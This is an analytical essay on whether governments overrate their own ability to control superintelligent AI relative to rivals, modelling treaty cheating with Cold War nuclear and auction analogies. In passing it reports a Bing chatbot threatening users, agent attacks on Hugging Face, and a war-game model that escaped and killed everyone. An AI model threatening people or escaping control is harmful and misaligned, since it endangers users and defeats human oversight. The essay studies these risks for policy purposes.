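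On 20 May 1983, the KGB officer A. I. Samoilov described in a secret report, *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, how a main cooling pipe could break and the coolant escape within 10 to 25 seconds. The older units at Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl had no emergency system for flooding the core, and adding a protective shell to reactors of that design was practically impossible. He called these three plants the most dangerous in the country.

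Samoilov was right that the Chernobyl plant was dangerous and that nothing would contain a release, but he did not predict the 1986 accident. It began with a power surge in the fourth reactor, and of Chernobyl's reactors, his list of units without emergency flooding included only the first two. His memo is strong evidence that parts of the Soviet state knew about faults that its public experts denied. It does not show whether the leaders who were expanding the nuclear programme weighed his warning.

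Hendrie's letter shows the reverse on the American side. After speaking to the head of the Soviet electricity ministry through interpreters, he privately judged the new Soviet design "equivalent or better" compared with American safety arrangements. He was discussing a different type of reactor from the one at Chernobyl, so he and Denton could both have been right. Still, the chief American nuclear regulator rated a rival's technology as highly as his own country's at the height of the Cold War. Premise 3 describes what officials say in public better than what they believe in private.

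### A gap that needs no bias

Governments usually know more about their own safeguards than about a rival's, so they can reasonably estimate different risks for the two projects. Suppose AI projects have either good safeguards, with a 20% risk of losing control, or poor ones, with a 40% risk, and that both kinds are equally common. A state that has inspected neither project should estimate a 30% risk for each. If it then finds that its own safeguards are good, it should lower its own estimate to 20% and leave the rival's at 30%.

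The table applies the earlier model to this example, with W = 1, L = 1 and D = 9. The last column shows how sure the state has to be that its rival is complying before it will hold back.

| What the state has found | Own risk | Rival's risk | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either project | 30% | 30% | 26% |
| Its own safeguards are good | 20% | 30% | 55% |
| Its own safeguards are poor | 40% | 30% | 6% |
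| Both projects' safeguards are good | 20% | 20% | 44% |
| Its own are good and the rival's are poor | 20% | 40% | 62% |

An accurate inspection at home can therefore make an agreement much harder to keep, even when no one is overconfident. As in the earlier example, most of the effect comes from the state's lower estimate of its own risk, and the gap between the projects adds only 11 points. Two states with good safeguards could also each reasonably believe that its own project is safer, though they can't both be right.

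Knowing less about a rival's system does not by itself justify a higher estimate of its risk, only a less certain one. A state's ability to find and fix its own faults does not justify a higher estimate either, unless there is reason to think the rival does not do the same. Western experts had such a reason in the Soviet case. Wilson and his colleague cite the physicist Andrei Sakharov's view that secrecy stopped Soviet engineers from checking one another's calculations.

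Secrecy can also mislead people who reason well. Investigators examined Three Mile Island publicly and in great detail, as The Christian Science Monitor noted in *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?*, while other countries could hide their accidents. When an NRC team visited the Soviet Union in 1978 and asked about a reported nuclear disaster there in the late 1950s, its hosts said they knew nothing about it, according to the NRC's report. An unbiased Soviet citizen who compared the accidents reported in newspapers would have concluded that American reactors were more dangerous. Two AI programmes with identical records would look just as different if only one published its incidents.

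Governments may know less about their own safeguards than the table assumes. Tony Benn, a former British energy secretary, complained that his own officials had kept leaks at the Windscale nuclear site from him and that he had learned about them from the news. After Chernobyl, the Soviet press published radiation levels that were 1% or less of the true figures. Sakharov, one of the best Soviet physicists, admitted in *Mankind Cannot Do Without Nuclear Power* that these figures had reassured him, which he blamed partly on his own preconceptions and wishful thinking. Information that his wife brought back from the West corrected him, so in this case foreigners knew more about the Soviet accident than he did.

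### Separating the reasonable part from the excess

If private knowledge fully explained the gaps between states' estimates of their own risk and their rivals', those gaps would average out to zero. In the example above, half of all states find poor safeguards at home and put their own risk 10 points above the rival's, while the other half put it 10 points below. If states on average put their own risk 10 points below their rivals', private knowledge could not explain that gap unless those states really were safer than the rivals they were judging.

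Inspections provide another test, because any gap that came from private knowledge should shrink, or turn into a difference that both sides accept, once each side has seen the other's safeguards. As Fearon argued about war, rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimates. Hendrie's conversation and Lapshin's tour both ended with an official speaking well of the other country's safety, which suggests that part of the Cold War gap came from ignorance. But Lapshin was a guest speaking at a press conference, so politeness could explain some of what he said. Hendrie had less reason to be polite in a letter to an American physicist.

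Officials' response to an accident abroad shows whether they look for similarities as well as differences. Suppose a rival loses control of an AI system because staff switched off a monitoring tool to meet a deadline. Officials who raise their estimate of the rival's risk but not of their own should be able to show that their staff could not do the same. If they mention only that the rival uses a different model, they are distancing themselves from the accident.

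The cleanest test would be an experiment in which officials read a description of an AI project's safeguards. Researchers would tell half of them that the description came from their own country and half that it came from the rival. Any difference between the two groups' average estimates of the danger would come from the label alone. Some of that difference might still be reasonable, since officials may have grounds to doubt a rival's paperwork. The researchers could remove those grounds by telling both groups that the same neutral inspectors had confirmed every detail, and any remaining difference would be bias.

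### Fear of a rival who keeps control

The political scientist Robert Jervis found that states tend to see a rival as more centralised and disciplined than it is. If so, officials should expect the rival to control its AI fairly well, which is nearly the opposite of premise 3.

The Soviet nuclear programme shows how large this mistake could be. The Soviet Union controlled its reactors less tightly than an outsider might have expected of a one-party state with a planned economy. When a cable fire cut power to the main equipment at an Armenian nuclear plant in 1982, staff panicked and left their posts, according to Samoilov. Four years later, the operators at Chernobyl ran an unauthorised test. Semenov had described a system with three separate safety inspectorates, and Bernthal reported after the accident that the Soviets were only then centralising responsibility for safety.

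Officials who overestimate a rival's discipline have more reason to fear that the rival will win. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars because they feared a rival's decisive lead.

In the model, this fear does not depend on the asymmetry. Suppose officials consider defeat by a rival as bad as a catastrophe, so that L and D are both 9. They then expect to lose 9 if the rival's system arrives first, whether they put the rival's risk of losing control at 1% or 90%. With W at 1 and their own risk at 30%, they would need to be 64% sure that the rival was complying before they held back. Correcting their estimate of the rival's risk would not change that threshold, but evidence that the rival was complying could still restrain them.

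Jervis's finding also suggests they might misread that evidence. If a company in the rival state trained a forbidden system without its government's knowledge, officials who assumed tight central control would probably take this as proof that the government was cheating. With a threshold of 64%, one such mistake could start a race.

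## Why the state that cheats tends to be the most confident one

Any signatory can break an agreement on its own, so the agreement depends more on the lowest estimate of the risk of losing control than on the average one. If only states with low estimates cheat, most cheaters will have underestimated the risk, even if states judge it correctly on average. Overconfidence could therefore defeat the loss-of-control deterrent even if premise 2 is false of governments in general.

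### The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described the same problem in auctions in 1971. As Thaler (1988) explains in *The Winner's Curse*, several firms may bid for drilling rights that would be worth the same to any of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average, but some are too high. The firm with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated the oil and may lose money or make a smaller profit than it expected.

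The winner of an auction can overpay even when bidders underestimate the prize on average. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. By analogy, governments could overestimate the danger of AI on average and still include one confident enough to cheat.

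In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) extend the idea to actions that any one member of a group can take but that affect the whole group. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, released some because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

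In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, N agents judge an initiative whose true value is V. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, and an agent goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

When V is negative, everyone should hold back, but P rises towards 1 as N grows. If the errors are normally distributed and V is one standard deviation below zero, P is already about one half with four agents.

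### Five states, one risk

Rendall and colleagues apply the curse to AI and warn that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. How badly that actor misjudges the danger depends on how many states can race and how much their estimates vary.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, every state's project has an actual 30% risk of loss of control. Each state is as likely to overestimate the risk as to underestimate it. The errors have a standard deviation of ln 3 on a logarithmic scale, so about two thirds of estimates fall between 10% and 90%. (About one in seven exceeds 100%, which can be treated as certainty of losing control.) As in the earlier model with D at 9, a state that trusts its rivals cheats if its estimate is below 10%.

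The lowest of five such estimates averages 1.16 standard deviations below the truth, which gives 30% × 3^(−1.16), or about 8%. The lowest of two averages 0.56 standard deviations below, which gives about 16%. The table also covers states that rely partly on the same evidence and so make some of the same errors. "Half shared" means that half the variance of the errors is common to all the states. The pooled estimate is the average of the states' estimates on the logarithmic scale.

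| States able to race | Errors | Lowest estimate, typically | Chance that at least one state is below 10% | Chance that the pooled estimate is below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n/a | 30% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | Independent | 16% | 29% | 8% |
| 5 | Independent | 8% | 58% | 1% |
| 2 | Half shared | 19% | 25% | 12% |
| 5 | Half shared | 12% | 41% | 10% |
| Any number | Fully shared | 30% | 16% | 16% |

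If five states make independent errors in estimating the risk, an agreement among them will more likely than not include one that would cheat. A state that cheats typically estimates the risk at about 6%, however many states there are. Studying only the cheaters would suggest that states underestimate the risk fivefold, although half of all states in this example overestimate it.

Selection matters less when only two states can race. The more optimistic of the two typically puts its own risk of losing control at 16%, so it would not cheat on a rival it fully trusted. But if it puts the rival's risk at 16% too, it needs to be 58% sure that the rival is complying before it will comply itself, compared with 26% for a state that estimates both risks correctly.

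Rendall and colleagues name China and the United States as the countries at the forefront of AI, so two is a reasonable number of capable states for now. They also cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few of those programmes could build a superintelligence today, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make it possible eventually on widely available hardware. With twenty capable states and independent errors, the chance that at least one would cheat is 97%.

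Governments that read the same research and test similar systems would share much of their evidence, which makes it less likely that only one of them is too optimistic. But it also makes it more likely that they all make the same mistake. If their errors are fully shared, there is a 16% chance that every state would cheat, and comparing estimates would not reveal the mistake.

The example assumes that states want the same things and differ only in what they believe. As in the earlier model, a state whose leaders mind a catastrophe less could estimate the risk correctly and cheat anyway. The more states differ in what they want, the less we can infer about a state's confidence from its decision to cheat.

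### Correcting for the curse

In theory, a careful state could allow for the curse. Rational bidders in an auction bid less than their own estimate because they ask what the rights are probably worth if everyone else has valued them lower. The agents in the model can make the same adjustment. If an agent would act on any estimate above zero when no one else could act, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that it should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations when one other agent could also act, and at least 1 when three others could.

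In the AI example, a state that assumes its estimate is the lowest of five should multiply it by about 3.6, which raises 8% back to 30%. With two states, the factor is about 1.9. If every state did this, the chance that one of them cheats would fall from 58% to 7% with five states, and from 29% to 11% with two.

Bostrom and colleagues describe agents who care about the common good, but a covert racer also has a selfish reason to make this correction because, like a bidder, it would suffer from its own mistake.

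People are bad at such corrections, though, even when their own money is at stake. Thaler describes an exercise in which a buyer bids for a company worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owner, with every value equally likely. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and will accept any bid at or above it. If the owner accepts a bid of $60, a share is worth $30 to the owner on average and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer should expect to lose $15 a share. Any bid above zero loses money on average, but more than 90% of participants made one. In a later version, 69 business students played 20 rounds and saw the result each time, and only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

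Experience does not reliably help either. Construction managers who bid for contracts for a living did no better than students in a laboratory auction. The experimenters thought the managers relied on rules of thumb that worked only in their own trade. In another experiment, groups of three to five bidders made a profit, but groups of six or seven lost money, because people bid more aggressively against more rivals when they should have bid more cautiously. Governments might react to a crowded race in the same way.

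Fey and Ramsay (2011) explain in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* how a rational leader would correct for the curse before a war. If the enemy is about to attack, war will come whatever the leader decides. The leader should therefore assume that the enemy is holding back, and ask what that reveals about the enemy's view of its chances of winning.

The equivalent question for a state considering cheating is why its rival is complying. If the rival complies because its engineers think a superintelligence would escape control, its compliance is evidence that control is hard. But the rival may comply only because it fears inspectors or is short of chips, and then its restraint is little evidence about the danger.

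This reasoning can also make a state more confident. Unlike Fey and Ramsay's leader, a state that suspects its rival of cheating can't ignore that possibility, because joining the race might change who finishes first. It may also infer that the rival's engineers think control is feasible, and lower its estimate of the risk. The correction is therefore likely to be weakest in the states that most suspect their rivals.

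### Choosing among teams

Selection can also happen within a government. Suppose three teams offer to run a secret project, the actual risk is 30% for each, and their estimates vary as in the earlier example. The lowest estimate is typically about 12%. A leader who relies on the lowest estimate has a 40% chance of getting one below the 10% threshold, compared with 7% for a leader who relies on the middle estimate.

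If two states can race and each has three teams estimating the risk of losing control, there are six estimates in total. If the errors are independent, the lowest estimate is typically about 7%. Cheating can therefore be likely even with only two states, if each leader listens to the most confident team. Teams in the same country would share much of their training and evidence, which would reduce this effect. But teams that doubted they could control a superintelligence might never offer to build one, leaving the leader to choose only among optimists.

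Smith and Winkler (2006) call the general problem the optimizer's curse. People who choose the option with the best estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In a correction to some of their figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

A leader who chooses the most confident team may therefore get a somewhat safer project. If the teams' actual risks center on 30% and vary as much as the errors in their estimates, the team with the lowest estimate typically claims a risk of about 8% but has an actual risk of about 16%. That is about half the risk of a typical project, but twice what the leader believes.

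A state will also choose the method of control it thinks best. Van den Steen (2004) shows in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* that rational people who start from different beliefs are more likely to choose an action whose chances of success they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate. They therefore tend to overestimate their control over the outcome and to expect to outperform others.

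Suppose there are two methods of controlling a superintelligence, each with an actual 30% risk of losing control. One state puts the risk at 20% for the first method and 40% for the second, and its rival believes the reverse. If each state uses the method it considers safer, each puts its own risk at 20% and the other's at 40%. Premises 2 and 3 are then true of both states, although neither underestimates risk in general. In the earlier model, each state would need to be 62% sure that the other was complying before it held back.

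This explanation requires states to keep their different starting beliefs when they learn that others disagree. The resulting gaps in belief don't average out to zero, as gaps from private knowledge do, because each state favours its own choice.

### Why removing bias would not be enough

Training officials to avoid optimism bias and the illusion of control would help if those biases lower the average estimate of the risk. If they lowered the typical estimate from 30% to 15%, the lowest of five estimates would be about 4%, and removing the bias would raise it to 8%. That is still below the threshold, because the estimates would still vary from state to state. For the chance that any of five states would cheat to fall to one in twenty, the typical error would have to shrink from a factor of 3 to a factor of about 1.6.

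Estimates that precise would require much better evidence about how superintelligent systems behave. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that rare disasters leave little data, so people must rely on models, and different models give very different conclusions. He thinks laws, markets and negotiations often limit the curse, but less so for extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

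More evidence won't necessarily make a state less confident, either. In *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, Van den Steen (2011) finds that rational people with different starting beliefs tend to overestimate the precision of their estimates, and tend to do so more as they receive more data.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to offset the curse. They could pool their evidence or adjust their own estimates, as above. They could also "comply in action, defy in thought", accepting the group's decision while keeping their own opinions.

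In the example, five states with independent errors that all acted on the pooled estimate would cheat 1% of the time, instead of 58%. If half the error were shared, they would cheat 10% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite a case in which competing researchers deferred to the group. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA to discuss its safety together, and they kept to the moratorium until scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

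Critics of the principle point to dissenters who turned out to be right, but such cases give only weak support to a state that wants to build superintelligence secretly. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, stresses that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit the principle might not have improved history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably would not have. But a society can survive many mistaken leaks and benefit from the good ones, while it might not survive one mistaken attempt at superintelligence.

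Deference is harder between rival states than between microbiologists. Bostrom and colleagues note that many international questions have no relevant international law, and that if each nation follows its own laws, the most optimistic nation still decides. They also imagine five nations voting on a project that one of them intends to pursue whatever the result. A vote among only the states able to build a superintelligence might also be skewed, because some cautious states would have chosen never to acquire the means.

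The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat shows how fear of a rival can override restraint. In 1939 he realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to believe that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

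A state also has reason to distrust its rivals' estimates of the danger, since they might exaggerate it to scare the state off. The rivals could support their estimates with test results, but the results might reveal how advanced their systems are.

Even a state that accepted the group's estimate might still race. In the two-state example, accepting a pooled estimate of 30% would reduce the trust the optimist needs from 58% to 26%. That makes restraint much easier, but the optimist would still need some evidence about what the rival is doing.

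## What governments and developers say about their own AI and their rivals'

The people who might build a superintelligence have said a lot about its dangers, and their statements can help check premises 2 and 3. The best evidence would be one speaker's estimates of the chance of losing control of their own system and of a rival's system with similar abilities. No speaker in the table gives both estimates, but each one judges both their own side and a rival's.

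The 2015 and 2018 statements are from private emails between OpenAI's founders, which became public through OpenAI's blog and Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. The forum post *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The 2024 statement comes from Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) in September and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November. Rendall and colleagues cite Donald Trump's remarks.

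| Date | Speaker | On their own side | On the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2015 | Altman, to Musk | A new laboratory would make safety "a first-class requirement" | Better for "someone other than Google" to build it first |
| January 2018 | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, to Musk | OpenAI is "uniquely" on course to solve safety, in outline, within three years | Other institutions' work on control is a "fig leaf" |
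| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | With a two-month lead, the United States would race "no holds barred" | China might apply less caution |
| September 2026 | Trump | A smart president is enough to rein in AI | The United States is leading China and will stay ahead |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Anthropic has had incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe | Not building AI at all could leave it to authoritarian powers |
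| November 2026 | Amodei | The right choices can make the risks "very small" | Authoritarian states must not build AI first |

None of these statements quantifies either side's risk. Only Brockman and Aschenbrenner compare how careful the two sides are. The others are about who builds advanced AI first.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Altman told Musk in 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In February 2016, Musk wrote that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A company can only rule the world with an AI that obeys it, so Musk was assuming that DeepMind would keep control.

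In September 2017, Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that they shared Musk's worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create a dictatorship using artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They added that the company structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator too. They admitted that they had not thought seriously about what success would mean, because doing so had seemed hubristic.

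In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted told Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its research was dangerous and might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that openness could help "someone unscrupulous" with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe AI, and that OpenAI should therefore share less as AI came closer. This was a reasonable answer to the article the correspondent had recommended, but it turned a warning about OpenAI's conduct into a warning about someone else's, and its remedy left OpenAI free to build its own AI.

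Brockman's email of January 2018 is the clearest private example of premise 3, but it was also a pitch to an important backer. Earlier that day, Musk had written that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he might reduce his involvement to almost nothing. Brockman replied that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and he credited the "fig leaf" criticism of other institutions to Musk, so he was partly telling Musk what Musk already believed. He also wrote that it would not matter who won if everyone died, so he took loss of control seriously and thought OpenAI would be the one to prevent it.

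Brockman claimed that OpenAI would solve safety "in broad strokes" within three years, a period that ended in January 2021. Two years later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, was threatening its users, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025). Brockman's claim was too vague for anyone to say exactly how wrong he was.

Sutskever made a more precise forecast in July 2017, when he wrote that OpenAI would "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples" by the end of August. Adversarial examples are inputs altered to fool an AI system. Nine years later, Rendall and colleagues describe the most advanced systems' vulnerability to clever manipulation as a well-documented problem.

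He was also too optimistic about robotics, predicting in the same email that it would be completely solved within three years. But he was roughly right that OpenAI's system would soon beat the best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. These are a few forecasts by one person, and they resemble those of the clinical trial leaders who were too hopeful about trials they were running themselves.

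### A lead as a margin of safety

Aschenbrenner does not think American AI would be safe. He expects extreme risks when AI begins to improve itself very quickly, and thinks developers may have to stop for six months partway through to check that they can trust their systems. He argues that the United States could do that with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one.

He claims that China could get through the dangerous period faster and overtake the United States if it were willing to apply less caution. By caution he means both sensible safety work and what he calls unreasonable regulation and delay. He also expects China to steal American algorithms, or a finished American system, unless the laboratories improve their security. Musk expressed a similar worry in July 2017, writing that the Chinese government "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

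The two sides' systems would clearly be comparable only if one side stole the other's. A stolen copy has the same design as the original, so if the thief is more likely to lose control of it, the reason must be how the thief's engineers handle it. They might understand it less well than the people who trained it. If they are equally competent, an American official who puts the risk of losing control at 10% for the original and 40% for the copy would have to explain the difference.

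If Aschenbrenner is right that a long lead makes a project safer, the safest time to build a superintelligence is when the rival is not building one, which is a problem for an agreement. Suppose officials put the risk of losing control at 40% in a close race and at 8% with a two-year lead. A rival that keeps the agreement gives them that lead. In the earlier model, where the threshold is 10%, they would therefore cheat on a rival that complied, even though they fear a race. The weakness in their reasoning is that inspectors get another chance to find a secret project every month. Officials who expected discovery would hurry, and would lose some of the safety the lead was supposed to provide.

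Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful. He argues that by the time governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also understand that being months behind could mean being behind for good, so their temptation to race would grow along with their fear.

In the model, an official who expects only a modest gain from winning (W = 0.2), sets the harm from catastrophe at D = 9 and puts the risk at 5% will hold back, because the risk exceeds the threshold of about 2%. If briefings then persuade the official that the prize is 15 times as large (W = 3) and that the risk is 20%, the threshold rises to 25%, and the official cheats despite being four times as worried. If the briefings also made the catastrophe look 15 times as bad, the threshold would stay at about 2% and the deterrent would hold. So it matters whether officials learn about the size of the danger as quickly as the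 size of the prize.

### Developers who call their own systems dangerous

Amodei's September essay is strong counter-evidence to the idea that developers always see the danger in other labs. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He argued that treating that attack as one company's failure would be a mistake and that every leading developer should act as if it had happened to them, which is the reverse of distancing through differencing.

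He did not conclude that Anthropic should stop building AI, and he explained why in a November essay. In his view, the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He believes that AI can be built safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

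Care surely changes the risk. But someone who believes this will estimate the danger largely from their own care, which they know much better than anyone else's. Experiments on the illusion of control suggest that people overestimate their influence most when they have little of it. Anthropic's promise to stop takes effect only if its own estimate of the danger rises, so it has the same limitation as the loss-of-control deterrent.

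Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts the theory without arguing for it, and says Amodei has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Such a motive wouldn't make the theory false, but it does make a developer's confidence weaker evidence than an outsider's.

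Amodei rejects one argument that premise 3 might suggest, writing that Anthropic's strategy does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Anthropic's case for an American lead rests mainly on how power is used. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies should lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern AI.

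Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI may escape human control and his wish for the United States to have an overwhelming lead. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to override every other source of national strength. Amodei's views are compatible if he thinks that loss of control is possible but avoidable, and that authoritarian victory would also be terrible. They are harder to reconcile for someone who thinks control is unlikely to work, because the lead would then be worth little to anybody.

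### What officials say

According to TIME, the AI Action Plan that Trump published in July 2025 acknowledges that the most advanced AI systems, which include American ones, "are poorly understood", and urges agencies to prioritise research on controlling them. It mentions neither AGI nor the risk of losing control of superhuman AI. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, said most people in the administration thought it unlikely that AI would rapidly improve itself.

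Officials who doubt that there will be a superintelligence to control have no fear of building one because of that doubt, not because they overrate American engineers. The doubt also removes most of their reason to cheat on an agreement. They become a danger to the agreement if they later accept that superintelligence is possible but keep their low estimate of the risk.

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he considered it "a distinct possibility" that the darker view of AI was correct. He still wanted the United States to win the AI race, but saw no point in winning with AI that worked against people. His successors are less concerned, so the estimate of the risk that guided American policy probably fell when Trump took office.

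An agreement on superintelligence would have to last through many such changes, and a state that signs out of fear may later have a leader who does not share that fear. In the example of five states with independent errors, the chance that at least one would cheat was 58%. The same arithmetic applies to five successive governments of one state if each estimates the risk afresh and makes its own errors. Permanent staff and shared evidence would reduce the figure.

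Trump has mostly discussed AI as a contest to win. In May 2026 he postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of advanced AI, explaining that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). He signed a weaker version on 2 June. After Amodei's September essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express. The article also quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

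In the model, Bessent's remark corresponds to a very large L, which matters only to a state that suspects its rival of cheating. Trump's dismissal of the danger corresponds to a low p, which can lead a state to cheat even on a rival it trusts. Neither man was claiming that Chinese AI was more likely than American AI to escape control. On this evidence, premise 2 fits the Trump administration better than premise 3 does.

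Chinese reactions to Amodei's plan were also about power. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and preserve American dominance. This is a judgement about American motives, and it doesn't show how well Chinese officials think either country could control a superintelligence.

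Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, much of the talk about dangerous rivals reflects American politics and is little evidence about states in general. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were racing, but they warn that the story could push it into racing.

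A government's public silence is weak evidence of what it privately believes, as the Soviet nuclear programme showed. The Chinese government could privately be more confident than the American one, or more afraid.

In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Governments that want such a hotline presumably think one of them might have an accident, but neither has to say that its own AI might be the cause.

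### Exercises and polls

Policy exercises put people closer to the position of a government deciding whether to race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the results of a scenario that RAND ran six times. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months, then that an American company claimed to have already reached AGI and was asking for government support on that basis. They had to recommend a course of action to the president.

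Participants who played down threats to humanity relative to the threat of falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. This supports premise 1, that perceived risk affects what people choose to do. But it cannot show whether the perception of risk or the policy preference came first, because someone who already wants to beat China has a reason to play down the danger.

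The scenario would be a good test of premises 2 and 3 because it includes an American and a Chinese project with the same aim. The main findings that Predd and colleagues list concern how far to trust claims about AI's abilities, what was slowing the companies down and how long the first country's advantage would last. In a future run, the organisers could ask each participant at the start to estimate the chance that the American project would lose control of its AI and the chance that the Chinese project would. They could then see whether the gap between the two estimates predicted who wanted to race.

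TIME describes a different game, Intelligence Rising, in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers met in Paris and competed in teams to build AGI. When human-level AI was within reach, nobody spent any of that turn's resources on safety research. Later, one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped and killed everyone.

That team went ahead despite its doubts, so it was not overconfident and looks more like a state that races because it expects its rival to race. TIME reports that the players distrusted one another's intentions, and no agreement seems to have restrained them. The game's designers think that powerful AI will arrive soon and will probably be dangerous, and they built this into the rules. Players also lose nothing when humanity dies in the game, so one game in Paris is weak evidence of how frightened a real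 government would be.

Officials have played such games too. Sullivan told TIME that in 2022 he began a planning process in which officials from several departments played out possible American and Chinese moves against each other in the White House Situation Room. The results are secret, but they might contain the best evidence of how a government compares its own risks with a rival's.

Polls have so far measured worry about AI in general. Ferguson cites one in which two thirds of Americans were concerned about the rapid development of AI and 76% thought it needed regulation, including almost 80% of Trump voters. In a 2023 survey of researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Many people therefore do not think control is easy, but neither question distinguished AI built at home from AI built by a rival,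 so we cannot tell from the answers whether people think their own country's engineers are safer than a rival's.

### Belief, lobbying and bargaining

People who say a rival must not win often benefit from saying so. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the AI war (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Two months later, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, cited the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in a submission to the White House, and TIME reports that he wanted regulations cut. Leading the Future, a political committee supported by Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would let China take the lead. It raised more than $125 million in a year, according to Ferguson.

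Rendall and colleagues suspect that some promoters of the race story believe it while others deliberately exaggerate the Chinese threat. They compare the promoters' lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain overstated foreign dangers. A financial motive does not prove a speaker insincere, since a company can profit from a fear its managers really have.

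It is hard to tell from Brockman's record what he believes. In a 2018 email, he told Musk that OpenAI needed to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook and that it would not destroy the world in a close race. By 2026 he was funding a committee that used China as an argument against AI rules. He may have changed his mind, he may think that rules would not make AI safer, or he may have written the email mainly to keep Musk as a donor.

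A company's warnings about its own products look more trustworthy, because companies do not usually advertise that what they sell might escape. Trump apparently found Amodei's warning suspicious for that reason, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

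Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A slowdown would suit a company in that position. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with a strong lead pauses at a much lower level of danger than the state behind it. So a leader that calls for a pause may be only moderately afraid, and the same call from a company in last place would be better evidence of fear.

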